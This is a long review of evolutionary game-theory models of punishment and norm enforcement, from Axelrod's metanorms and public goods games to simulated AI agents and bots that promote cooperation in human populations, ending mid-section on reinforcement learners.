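An audience therefore doubles the number of escalated fights and removes more than two thirds of the average payoff. Winning is worth more than the resource itself because it also makes the next eavesdropper back down. Most eavesdroppers leave a Hawk alone, since it has won its last contest about 74% of the time. A Dove has won only about 9% of the time, so eavesdroppers nearly always attack it, which greatly reduces the payoff from peaceful behaviour.

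Eavesdropping prevents some fights. Animals in this population choose hawk 63% of the time. If they did so at random at that rate, both animals would fight in about 40% of contests, rather than the actual 33%. Each eavesdropper benefits from avoiding likely winners, but this gives every other animal more reason to become a winner.

The result depends on all animals being equally strong, so that a past win can't help predict the next fight except through how eavesdroppers will react. If animals differ in strength, a win is also evidence that the winner is strong. Weak animals that would otherwise have challenged it can then stay away, so an audience may make fights rarer. Relatedness also matters, since Baker and colleagues found that Doves take over and fighting stops among close enough relatives.

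Eavesdroppers remember who won a fight but not who attacked, so they reward successful aggression and pick on its victims. Bystanders would help enforce a rule only if they treated an animal worse for breaking it.

### Punishing animals that refuse to share

Ownership avoids fights by giving the whole resource to one side. *Emergence and Collapse of the Norm of Resource Sharing* (Horiuchi, 2015) examines whether strangers could share instead, as people often do just after a disaster. In an earlier model (2012), Horiuchi added a strategy called Association to the game. It shares with opponents that share and punishes those that do not. This means it punishes Hawks, but also Bourgeois owners, who are following the ownership rule when they keep what they own.

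In Horiuchi's model, Doves could become common when Association was present, but this did not last. Doves are second-order free riders because they share but never punish. They can replace Associations just as Mice can replace Retaliators. Once too few punishers are left, Hawks or Bourgeois animals can invade, and they occasionally did.

The 2015 simulation left out Association to test whether sharing could survive without it. A hundred agents live at random points along a line, and each is a Hawk, a Dove or a Bourgeois. Whenever a resource appears, the program draws a random group of agents, and the one nearest the resource becomes its finder. Another random agent arrives as the intruder, and the two play the game with the finder as owner. Later, an agent may compare its earnings with those of a random sample and copy the top earner's strategy if that agent earned more.

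In the runs that favoured sharing, nearly all resources appeared close to the middle of the line, and having ten times as many resources raised an agent's payoff by only about a quarter. An agent near the middle therefore had little reason to risk a fight over one more item, and Doves took over for thousands of turns before Bourgeois displaced them.

Horiuchi measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. The coefficient rose from 0.11 under the Doves to 0.79 under Bourgeois in a run where each resource was worth twice the cost of a fight, and from 0.11 to 0.77 in a run where it was worth half the cost. The set-up explains the increase. These runs drew 20 candidates for each resource, so if every resource appeared exactly in the middle, the ten agents living nearest the middle would be the finders about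 90% of the time. Doves share what they find with whoever arrives, while Bourgeois finders keep all of it.

The new order was also stable. Across 1,000 simulations with random settings, Doves made up about 39 of the 100 agents after 1,000 turns but only about 5 after 100,000, by which time Bourgeois had 92. However, it didn't reliably reduce costly fights. Their frequency fell by about half in the run with the valuable resource, from 1.19 to 0.56, but rose slightly in the other, from 0.54 to 0.60.

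Early on, Hawks often attacked the richest agents in the middle, which kept Bourgeois from succeeding there. Once Doves took over and few Hawks were left, a Bourgeois agent in the middle could get rich undisturbed. Horiuchi suggested that the Hawks had in effect been punishing the rich and so maintaining equality. Hawks attack any opponent, so they were not enforcing a rule, but sharing was no longer protected once they became rare.

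How far this result applies to other populations depends on how the agents learn. An agent at the edge of the line almost never finds anything, so giving ownership to the finder is a divisive rule in Grafen's sense, and agents at the edge should have little reason to respect it. They respect it in the simulation because they copy the richest agent they see, whose strategy works so well mainly because of where that agent lives. Agents that instead learned what worked best in their own position might challenge finders more often.

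## Punishment in groups, and who pays for it

The contests so far involved two animals, with at most a neighbour or an audience present. When a member of a group breaks a rule, everyone else often loses a little, and any of them could punish the rule-breaker. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated such a group to see whether its members would keep a rule in force if each decided for itself whether to punish.

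### Axelrod's norms game

Twenty agents each get a chance to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points and each of the other nineteen loses 1, so the group loses 16 overall. For each chance, any given agent has a probability S of seeing the defection. S can be anything from 0 to 1, and the potential defector knows it before deciding. An agent that sees the defection may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

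A strategy has two traits, boldness and vengefulness (V). An agent defects whenever S is below its boldness, and V is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. The agents reproduce after four rounds. Those with payoffs well above the average leave two offspring, those well below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Mutation occasionally changes a trait.

A defector expects to lose 19 × S × V × 9 = 171SV points in fines. If everyone always punishes, defecting is profitable only when S is below 3/171, or about 1.8%. If everyone punishes one time in seven, the threshold rises to about 12%.

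The witnesses, however, have almost no reason to punish. An agent keeps the same strategy for life, so punishing it does not improve its later behavior. Punishment does weaken a rival in the competition to leave offspring, but taking 9 points from one of nineteen rivals lowers the rivals' average score by less than half a point, while the punisher loses 2 points.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that in the long run vengefulness would die out and boldness would take over. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed. They also showed mathematically that the only stable population is one of fully bold agents that never punish.

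### Punishing agents that look away

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish those who fail to punish. If an agent sees a defection and ignores it, each of the eighteen others may notice, again with probability S. Those that notice may take 9 points from that agent, losing 2 themselves. An agent that ignores a defection therefore loses 18 × S × V × 9 = 162SV points on average. With S at 5% and everyone fully vengeful, that is 8.1 points, so the agent does better by giving up 2 points to punish the defector. The norm held in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

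The remedy assumes that a single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment. If the two were separate, an agent could punish defectors to avoid being punished itself but leave the punishment of non-punishers to others, which would repeat the second-order free-rider problem one level up. Galan and Izquierdo thought a norm was unlikely to last without this link, but *The evolution of metanorms*, a 2009 replication that broadly supported Axelrod, concluded that the link was not necessary.

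### What happened when the simulation ran longer

In Galan and Izquierdo's runs, as in Axelrod's, the norm was in place almost every time after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed over a million generations.

Their analysis explains why. With metanorms there are two stable states, collapse and one in which every agent always punishes and defects only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. This threshold follows from the payoffs. A defector gains 3 points and takes 1 from each rival, which puts it 4 points ahead of each of them. It then expects to lose 171S points from being punished, while each rival expects to lose 2S from punishing it. The defector therefore expects to lose 169S more than each rival, so defecting gives it an advantage only when 169S is less than 4.

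In this state, agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and a witness that ignores the defection is just as unlikely to be noticed. When S is 0.5%, a witness loses 0.8 points on average by ignoring the defection and 2 by punishing it, so forgiving agents do better. There are also long periods in which no agent defects, when vengefulness has no effect on payoffs and can drift downwards by chance, just as Mice can become common among Retaliators. If vengefulness is too low when an agent next defects, too few agents punish and the norm collapses.

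Galan and Izquierdo then varied some of Axelrod's settings:

| Change to the metanorms game | What happens to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | Collapses sooner, and recovers less often |
| Penalty for not punishing, and the cost of imposing it, cut to a tenth | Collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Holds in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | Collapses quickly and almost always |

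If the gain from defecting is larger, agents defect even when they are somewhat more likely to be seen. Witnesses that don't punish them are then also more likely to be caught, which keeps vengefulness high. A rule that agents often break may therefore be easier to enforce than one they rarely break.

The smaller penalties are probably more realistic than Axelrod's. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they rarely grumble at those who didn't complain. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 points per round by defecting and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish.

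Whether the collapse matters depends on how long a norm has to last, and the model does not specify how much time a generation represents. It also depends on mutation. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutation, any population whose members all share one strategy would keep it permanently, so the starting mix would influence the final outcome.

### How many punishers it takes

*Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simpler model that gives a formula for the number of punishers that cooperation needs. Members of a very large population meet in random groups of N to play a public goods game. Cooperators each contribute 1 to a pot, which is multiplied by r. Every cooperator then punishes every defector in its group, and each punishment reduces the cooperator's payoff by λ and the defector's by γ.

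Let x be the share of cooperators in the population. An agent's N − 1 partners include (N − 1)x cooperators and (N − 1)(1 − x) defectors on average. Cooperators and defectors benefit equally from what their partners contribute, so only three things separate them:

- A cooperator gets back only r/N of its own contribution, a loss of 1 − r/N.
- It also spends λ(N − 1)(1 − x) on punishing.
- A defector loses γ(N − 1)x in fines.

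The two do equally well when

γ(N − 1)x = 1 − r/N + λ(N − 1)(1 − x)

and solving for x gives the tipping point

x* = [(N − 1)λ + 1 − r/N] / [(N − 1)(γ + λ)]

With groups of five, r = 3, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the top is 0.4 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.8 and the bottom is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so x* is one third. The payoffs around that point are:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
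| 20% | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| 33% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 0.32 |

The population ends with everyone cooperating if it starts above one third, and with everyone defecting if it starts below. Doubling the fine lowers this tipping point to 18%, and halving the punisher's cost lowers it to 27%. The tipping point stays above zero while r is below N, so a lone enforcer among defectors still fails. Once everyone cooperates, the punisher's cost no longer matters, and any fine above 0.1 per punisher deters a lone defector.

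The formula depends on every cooperator punishing. Suppose everyone contributes but only a share p of the population punishes. A lone defector saves 0.4 by withholding its contribution and loses 4 × 0.5 × p = 2p in fines, so it gains by defecting when p is below 20%. Drift can bring p that low while nobody defects.

Feng and colleagues used the model to study a population split into two parts, A and B, where cooperators punish only defectors from the other part. Cooperation can survive if the two parts punish each other equally, but not if the punishment is too unequal. For example, if the cooperators in A cannot fine anyone, defecting is always more profitable in B. The cooperators in B then disappear, which leaves nobody to punish defectors in A.

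### Cooperation, or anything else

In their 1992 article *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd worked out what punishment can and cannot stabilize. In their model, unlike Axelrod's, the same group interacts repeatedly and some defectors start to cooperate after being punished.

Punishers can spread even when they are rare if each gains more from the cooperation it brings about than it loses by coercing all the others. In larger groups, one member's gain is less likely to exceed that loss. But second-order free riders keep punishers from taking over. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarize the result by saying that such punishment "cannot exceed a modest frequency".

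Boyd and Richerson's other solution was a strategy they called moralistic. A moralistic agent cooperates, and it punishes anyone who has not behaved as a moralistic agent should. That includes defectors, agents that fail to punish defectors, agents that fail to punish those non-punishers, and so on. The single rule removes the need for an endless series of separate ones. If the penalties are heavy enough, the strategy is stable once it is common.

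The same reasoning holds whatever behaviour the moralists demand. An agent complies because it would lose more by being punished than by complying, whether or not the group benefits. For example, if r is 0, everything the members contribute is destroyed. With the same group size, cost and fine as before, x* is then 1.4/2.4, or about 58%. Above that share, the population moves to a state where everyone destroys 1 point per game. Each member ends with −1, although all of them could have had 0, and a member that refuses ends with −2.

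People behave similarly in the laboratory. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a variation of the public goods game in which every contribution made both the contributor and the group poorer. Players still contributed more when they could punish each other, and ended up with less.

Boyd and Richerson's result is about whether a rule lasts, so it doesn't settle which rule a population will arrive at. One possible answer is that groups with useful rules outcompete groups with harmful ones. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of this idea, notes that once a group punishes violations, its members follow the rule out of self-interest, so selection between groups need not favour self-sacrifice. This competition can favour useful rules only if groups differ and the more successful ones spread. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution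 of moral norms* presents a model in which harmful norms were as likely to evolve as beneficial ones. It mattered in the model that following a norm lowered the individual's payoff, but not whether the group benefited.

### Paying for punishment in advance

Second-order free riders are hard to punish because nobody can identify them until somebody defects. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010), Karl Sigmund and colleagues proposed a form of institutional punishment that avoids this problem. Before each game, members may pay a fee into a pool that will finance sanctions, much as taxpayers finance a police force. An agent that contributes to the public good but does not pay the fee is visible immediately, even if everyone contributes.

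Members pay the fee whether or not anybody defects. In the five-player example with r = 3, each member earns 2 when all contribute, or 1.7 after a fee of 0.3. Members that punish individually instead still earn 2 each as long as nobody defects. An agent that contributes but skips the fee earns 0.3 more than those that pay it, so the pool has to fine it more than 0.3 to leave it worse off.

Sigmund and colleagues found that pool punishment prevailed when punishers also sanctioned second-order free riders. The group then received a lower payoff but cooperated more stably. Without those sanctions, individual punishment did better because it doesn't reduce punishers' payoffs when there is no one to punish.

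Both kinds of punishment also needed a way to get started. Sigmund and colleagues provided one by letting agents stay out of the game for a small fixed income. When most agents stay out, the groups that do form are small. With r = 3 and only two participants, each contributed point returns 1.5 to the contributor, so contributing is profitable even without punishment. As cooperators prosper, more agents join, the groups grow and defecting becomes profitable again. Eventually defectors lower payoffs below the fixed income and agents leave, which restarts the cycle.

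Punishers can become established while cooperators are common. Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment* describes an earlier model with the same cycle, in which punishers secured long-term cooperation if they became dominant before the defectors did. Boyd and the anthropologist Sarah Mathew called the model the first convincing account of how punishment could get started. The model works only if agents can leave and are better off leaving than staying in a group of defectors.

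### Punishers that attack cooperators

Most of these models allow agents to punish defectors but not cooperators. David Rand and Martin Nowak removed that restriction in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (2011). Their agents could cooperate, defect or stay out, and could punish any combination of the three types, which makes 24 strategies. Punishment no longer increased cooperation, and agents often punished cooperators.

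Each type can use punishment to keep out the type that would otherwise replace it. In the cycle just described, cooperators replace non-participants, defectors replace cooperators, and non-participants replace defectors. A non-participant that punishes cooperators therefore protects itself just as a cooperator does by punishing defectors. Rand and Nowak concluded that punishment is mostly a self-interested way of protecting oneself against competitors.

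A re-examination of the finding that frequent mutation helps cooperation showed that it depends on which kinds of punishment are possible. If agents can punish only defectors, mutation keeps supplying new punishers and defectors do badly. But if every kind of punishment is possible, mutation also supplies agents that punish cooperators, who then suffer as much as defectors and lose their advantage.

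The result depends heavily on the non-participants, which can punish and be punished in Rand and Nowak's model. In *Leaving the loners alone* (2012), Julián García and Arne Traulsen removed both possibilities. Cooperators that punished defectors then did well again, even though agents inside the game could still punish cooperators. Rand and Nowak's model is thus less damaging to enforcement than it first appears, at least where agents that opt out can neither punish nor be punished. It does show that a model can make punishment look beneficial simply by leaving out its misuse. Such misuse is plausible, since a few of Fehr and Fischbacher's third parties did punish cooperators.

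### Enforcers that defect or take bribes

An enforcer may also break the rule it enforces. In *Selfishness as second-order altruism* (2008), Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson modelled "selfish punishers", which exploit cooperators but punish other agents for doing so. Their gains from cheating help to offset their losses from punishing. Selfish behaviour then limits its own spread, and cooperators can survive alongside it. This solves the problem of who bears the burden of punishment, but it requires enough cooperators to exploit, and they bear that burden by being cheated.

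Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán reached a similar conclusion in *Power and corruption* (2011). In their model, cooperation could persist if enforcers defected and had enough power to avoid much of the punishment they imposed on others. They compared these enforcers to social insect workers that destroy other workers' eggs while laying their own. The result depends on unequal power, because a defecting enforcer punished as heavily as everyone else would lose its extra income.

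Bribery is more harmful because it removes the penalty. In the five-player example, an agent gains 0.4 by withholding its contribution. If it can escape the fine by paying the enforcer 0.3, it is still 0.1 better off than if it had contributed, and the enforcer gains too. The other agents have then paid for enforcement that no longer deters anyone.

*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (2014), by Sherief Abdallah and colleagues, added bribes to a model with both individual and institutional punishment. Without bribes, the central institution displaced individual punishers and kept cooperation stable, as in the model by Sigmund and colleagues. When agents could bribe the institution, cooperation broke down because no individual punishers were left to take over. A weaker institution did better because it left individual punishers in place, and they punished agents that had bribed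 it to avoid a fine. The advantage of a strong institution therefore depends on agents being unable to bribe it.

### Where to spend a limited budget

Researchers have recently modelled ways to reduce the payoff that enforcers give up to punish. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, placed agents on a grid, where each plays with its four nearest neighbours and sometimes copies a neighbour that earns more. Some cooperators never punish, and others always impose the same fine. A third type doubles both the fine and the payoff it gives up to impose it, in one version where at least half the group cooperates and in the other where less than half does.

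Punishers could eliminate defectors with a 10–20% lower basic fine if they doubled it in cooperative groups rather than in uncooperative ones. With r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4 per punishment, defectors dominated until the basic fine reached about 0.46, after which punishers that doubled it in cooperative groups took over most of the grid. Punishers that doubled their fines in uncooperative groups usually died out, leaving those with a fixed fine. Doubling in cooperative groups therefore lowers the required basic fine by a similar amount compared with using a fixed fine, which Lee and colleagues put at about 15%.

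The cost of punishing explains much of the difference. A lone punisher among four defectors spends 1.6 on ordinary fines and would spend 3.2 on doubled ones, with little chance of changing the outcome. In a group with a single defector, a punisher spends only 0.8 on a doubled fine, and several punishers may fine the defector at once. Defectors next to cooperative areas pay more than they would under a fixed fine, because the doubled fine is about 0.92. The result also depends on the grid, where cooperators form clusters and punishers can advance along the edges of these clusters, and a population that mixes at random has no such edges.

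In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) asked instead which agents an institution should target. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma as cooperators, defectors, punishers or rewarders. Punishers and rewarders also cooperate, but punishers pay to punish defectors and rewarders pay to reward cooperation. An outside institution can add to or subtract from the payoff of any type, and pays for each agent it targets.

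Cooperation and total welfare both fell when the institution in the model penalized punishers. Governments often have reasons to discourage private enforcement, for example because they regard it as vigilantism. Without the institution, a punisher earns εy less than a cooperator that does not punish, where ε is the payoff lost by punishing a defector and y is the share of defectors. This gap approaches zero as defectors become rare. A penalty θ widens it to εy + θ, so punishers earn less even if nobody defects. The institution is therefore spending money to remove agents that were enforcing the rule even though doing so lowered their own payoff. Penalizing defectors was the only kind of institutional punishment that worked consistently.

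Rewarding the agents that punish or reward others raised both cooperation and welfare, while subsidizing ordinary cooperators had little effect. A punisher earns more than a second-order free rider whenever the reward θ is greater than εy. If punishing costs 1 and the reward is 0.2, this holds as long as fewer than 20% of the population defect. The reward also stops drift from eliminating punishers when nobody defects, but the institution has to keep paying it, just as members of Sigmund's groups have to keep paying the fee.

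Nguyen and colleagues assume that the institution can tell the four types apart. They also place it outside the competition, so it always acts and no rival can displace it. As a result, their model avoids the question of who pays the enforcer, which the other models were built to answer.

### When punishment raises the group's payoff

Punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished, but it can still leave a group better off if it produces enough additional cooperation. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) works out such a case.

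In the model, agents meet in random pairs, and one can give up c to give the other a benefit b. Each agent has a public reputation, good or bad. Agents that follow the strategy in the title help their next partner if somebody has just helped them. Otherwise they help partners with a good reputation and punish those with a bad one. An agent keeps its good reputation only if it follows all these rules.

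Without punishment, the population can settle at a mixture in which a share (b − 2c)/(b − c) follows the strategy and the rest never help anyone. If helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 5 to the recipient, that share is 75%. Punishment raises this share, so more agents help each other. Sasaki and Uchida found that average payoffs also rise if b is large enough compared with c and punishment takes enough from its target relative to what the punisher loses. If punishment takes too little from the target or too much from the punisher, the group is no better off than without it.

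The remaining defectors help solve second-order free riding. An agent that helps everybody will eventually help a defector, which gives it a bad reputation and makes it a target for punishment. Without defectors, such agents would keep their good reputations and could spread by drift. In this model the population therefore never reaches full cooperation, but the mix of strategies recovers from small disturbances. The mix also survives if keeping track of reputations slightly reduces the payoff from following the strategy, whereas punishment combined only with reputation does not.

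The population still has to start with enough agents that follow the strategy, or everyone ends up defecting. Sasaki and Uchida also assume that all agents see the same error-free reputations. A single mistake could turn a cooperator into a target, and agents that disagreed about who deserved punishment could punish one another.

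## AI agents with fixed rules placed in an evolving population

The institution in Nguyen and colleagues' model does not compete with anyone, so it can enforce a rule indefinitely. A designer could let an individual AI agent do the same by fixing its behaviour in software. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023), Booker, Miranda and colleagues added such agents to a population of simulated humans and compared two designs. A Samaritan AI helps everyone it meets, while a discriminatory AI helps only those it expects to cooperate.

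Any two agents meet once and decide at the same moment whether to help each other. Helping takes c from the helper and gives b to the recipient, where b is larger than c. With b = 2 and c = 1, a human gets the following from one encounter:

| | Cooperating human | Defecting human | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human who cooperates | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human who defects | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

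The humans learn by imitation. Every so often, one of them compares its average payoff with that of another agent picked at random, and copies that agent's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the other agent earns. The parameter β is called the intensity of selection. When it is 0, a human decides by a coin toss whether to copy. The higher it is, the more reliably humans copy agents that earn more and ignore those that earn less. The AIs never copy anyone.

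### Role models and rewards

A Samaritan AI gives humans no incentive to cooperate, because it helps defectors too. Cooperating lowers a human's average payoff by about c, however many Samaritans there are. But a Samaritan can still spread cooperation as a role model, because humans sometimes imitate agents that earn less than they do.

Suppose that k humans cooperate in a large population with M Samaritans. A defector can copy cooperation from any of k + M agents, but a cooperator can copy defection only from other humans. Copying someone who earns c more is e^(βc) times as likely as copying someone who earns c less, so the two flows balance when

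k + M = k·e^(βc), which gives k = M / (e^(βc) − 1)

If the result is larger than the number of humans, they all end up cooperating. With c = 1:

| β | Chance of copying an agent that earns 1 more | Cooperators per 100 humans, with 10 Samaritans | Samaritans per 100 humans for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 95 | 11 |
| 1 | 73% | 6 | 172 |
| 5 | 99% | fewer than 1 | about 14,700 |

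The discriminatory AI is useless as a role model, since it treats each human as that human treats others. It works through payoffs instead. With N humans, cooperating pays better than defecting if

M > 1 + Nc/(b − c)

For 100 humans, this means more than 101 AIs if b = 2 and more than 26 if b = 5. The condition does not depend on the intensity of selection, which affects only how reliably humans move towards the strategy with the higher payoff.

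Samaritans therefore need fewer agents than discriminatory AIs to achieve full cooperation when β is low, and more when β is high. In a large population with c = 1, the switch happens at a β of about 0.69 if b = 2 and about 0.22 if b = 5. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 humans, and concluded that Samaritans suit "slow-moving" societies and discriminatory AIs suit "fast-moving" ones. These labels are a bit misleading, because the result for Samaritans depends on β multiplied by c. The same people could count as slow-moving when a favour takes little effort and fast-moving when it takes a lot.

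Under strong selection, discriminatory AIs also have an advantage only when there are many of them. With b = 2, they have to outnumber the humans. If there are only 10 AIs of either kind per 100 humans and β is 5, almost every human defects.

*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that when humans can tell AIs from other humans, they cooperate more if they ignore the AIs' payoffs when deciding whether to copy them. If humans copy each other at β = 5 but copy AIs regardless of payoff, ten Samaritans sustain about five human cooperators instead of fewer than one, though five is still not many.

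### Refusing help compared with imposing a fine

Booker and colleagues present discriminatory AI as a form of third-party punishment. This stretches the term, since the AI is the agent that the defector would otherwise have exploited. Refusing to help is also a milder sanction than a fine, because the defector ends up where it would have been without the encounter and keeps whatever it has taken from others. The AI also saves c each time it refuses.

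A fine can take away those other gains. If the discriminatory AI also fined each defector 3 points, the advantage of cooperating with it over defecting would rise from 1 point to 4 when b = 2. About 25 AIs per 100 humans would then be enough, instead of about 100. But somebody would have to bear the cost of imposing the fines.

*Simple bots breed social punishment in humans* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) models bots that always cooperate and fine defectors. A bot gives up 0.1 of its own payoff to take 0.3 from any defector it meets. The simulated humans can punish too, and some defect and punish cooperators. Mutual cooperation is worth 1, and a defector gets an extra r by exploiting a cooperator, so a bot's fine outweighs the temptation only if r is below 0.3. With enough bots, most simulated humans still came to cooperate and punish defectors, both when everyone met everyone and on networks.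 This took more bots when the temptation was stronger.

Fixed bots also counter the drift from punishers to second-order free riders that undermined earlier enforcers. Humans can copy the bots' readiness to punish, but the bots never copy free riders, so in the model free riders gradually become punishers even though neither type earns more.

### AI agents that refuse unfair offers

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of 1, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1, and receivers either insist on 0.5 or accept anything. The 100 humans in each role copy only agents in the same role.

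Song and colleagues tested AI proposers that always offer half and AI receivers that refuse anything less. Refusing an offer of 0.1 is real punishment by the victim, since the receiver gives up 0.1 to deprive the proposer of 0.9. They also tested a discriminatory AI proposer, which offers half to receivers that insist on it and 0.1 to those that would accept 0.1.

Generous proposers did worst, because a receiver that accepts anything gets as much from them as one that insists on half. With strong selection (β = 100), they had no effect. The discriminatory proposer makes insisting on half profitable by offering more to receivers that are prepared to punish than to those that leave punishment to others. The drawback is that an employer programmed this way would pay the lowest wages to the workers willing to accept them.

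| AI design | Number needed at β = 100, according to Song and colleagues | Number needed before fairness pays in an unfair population |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers that refuse low offers | about 58 | more than 80 |
| Discriminatory proposers | about 8 | more than 25 |

The right-hand column follows from the payoffs. If all 100 human receivers accept anything and 58 AIs refuse low offers, a low offer earns an average of 0.9 × 100/158, or 0.57, which is still more than the 0.5 from a fair offer. The average falls to 0.5 with 80 AIs. When the AIs are discriminatory proposers and the humans are stingy, a receiver that insists on half breaks even at 25 AIs.

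Song and colleagues got lower numbers because they calculated where the population would spend its time over an unlimited period, in which even very unlikely changes eventually happen. With 58 AI receivers, each step towards fair offers is about a thousand times less likely than a step back, and fairness would have to spread this way through all 100 proposers. The higher numbers are the better guide for a population that starts out unfair. The ranking is the same with these numbers, but the discriminatory design has a smaller advantage.

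That design was also more sensitive to the payoffs. Fairness prevailed almost completely in about 50% of the settings tested with discriminatory proposers, compared with about 88% for the unconditional AIs. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 88% includes populations with up to 100 AIs in both roles at once.

### Agents that mimic the player they face

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) found no benefit from unconditional helpers in the public goods game. The study simulated 1,024 players in groups of five and replaced a share ρ of each player's partners with AI agents. Without AI agents, contributing benefits the individual only if the pot is multiplied by a factor r of at least 5, the group size.

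Requiring the AIs to contribute left this threshold at 5, because each player received a share of the AIs' contributions whether or not it contributed. When players could decide how their AIs behaved, they evolved to make the AIs contribute while continuing to withhold their own contributions.

Only AIs that mimicked the player lowered the threshold. If a player contributes, on average 4ρ AI partners contribute with it, so it gains from contributing when

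r(1 + 4ρ)/5 ≥ 1, which gives r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ)

The threshold drops to 2.5 when a quarter of the partners are AIs, to about 1.7 when half are, and to 1 when all are, at which point there is no longer a dilemma.

A mimicking agent is essentially a discriminatory AI in a larger group, and an agent required to contribute is a Samaritan. In Booker and colleagues' model, Samaritans spread cooperation because humans could copy them. In Hintze and Adami's model, players inherit their behaviour from successful players and never from AIs, so Samaritans have no way to influence them. Whether unconditional help works therefore depends on whether people copy AIs.

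Mimicking is harder in a real group than in this model, where each game counts only for one central player and all the AIs copy that player. In a group of five with r = 3, an AI that withholds its contribution because of one defector also reduces every cooperator's payoff by 0.6, whereas a fine would affect only the defector.

Unconditional help can make people contribute less. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) models groups of six that will probably lose everything unless enough members contribute. If three contributions are needed and three AIs always make them, the adaptive players mostly stop contributing. If the AIs contribute nothing, the players make up for it, at least when the risk is high. When the group needs five contributions, players contribute more alongside helpful AIs than unhelpful ones, because the helpful AIs make a difficult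 target achievable.

### Misjudged humans and enforcers that never change

Booker and colleagues' main results assume that the discriminatory AI always recognizes a defector. Suppose instead that it misjudges a share ε of the humans it meets, cooperators and defectors alike. A cooperator then gets (1 − ε)b − c from it on average and a defector gets εb, so in a large population the number of AIs per human has to exceed

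c / [(1 − 2ε)b − c]

With b = 2, an error rate of 10% raises the requirement from 100 AIs per 100 humans to 167. At 25%, no number of AIs is enough, because the reward for cooperating with an AI has disappeared. A larger benefit makes the design more tolerant of errors, and with b = 5 a 10% error rate raises the requirement only from 25 to 33. Hintze and Adami's mimics and Song and colleagues' discriminatory proposers also rely on perfect recognition.

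*Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined bots that do not distinguish cooperators from defectors and either add the same amount to the payoff of every player they meet or subtract it. When everyone meets everyone, the bots change all payoffs equally, so defection still wins. On a grid where the temptation to defect was low, bots that subtracted payoff kept cooperation high while making up only about a tenth of the population. They ended up mostly among defectors, which made it easier for clusters of cooperators to expand. However, adding more bots lowered the players' average payoff even where cooperation stayed high, because the bots took up places that partners could have filled and kept reducing their neighbors' payoffs.

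Real people may also respond to AIs differently than simulated imitators do. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports experiments in which bots gained less trust than people did by helping and punishing. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment with 1,152 participants, who cooperated with AI agents that had a fair persona about as much as with other people, but cooperated less with agents that had a cooperative or selfish persona. This counts against simple Samaritans, although the fair agents did not follow a strict rule and sometimes broke their promises.

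These models depend most on the assumption that AIs never change their rule. If the AIs were subject to selection too, Samaritans could replace discriminatory AIs by drift once all humans cooperated, just as Mice can replace Retaliators, and defection would become profitable again. Owners would also be tempted to change the rule deliberately. When b = 2, an AI that defects against a cooperating human earns 2 instead of 1, so a company that keeps its AI's earnings gains by switching it to defection, at least until people react.

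*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models also treat AI agents as independent, when in practice many may belong to the same company and act together. A single software update could then remove every enforcer at once.

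## Reinforcement learners given the power to punish

The fixed AI agents kept enforcing their rule because nothing in the models could change them. A reinforcement learner does change, and it punishes only if punishing has tended to raise its own reward. Victims sometimes learn to punish without help. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), simple learners that set prices learned to answer a rival's price cut with one of their own, though the same kind of learner did not retaliate when trading. Third parties have less to gain from punishing, so researchers have often added a reward for it. Their designs differ a lot in how much they leave for the agents to learn.

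### Five learners and a prisoner's dilemma

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compares second-party punishment, which it calls direct punishment, with third-party punishment. Each population had five agents that played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs.

The agents learn by Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and it corrects the estimate after every action:

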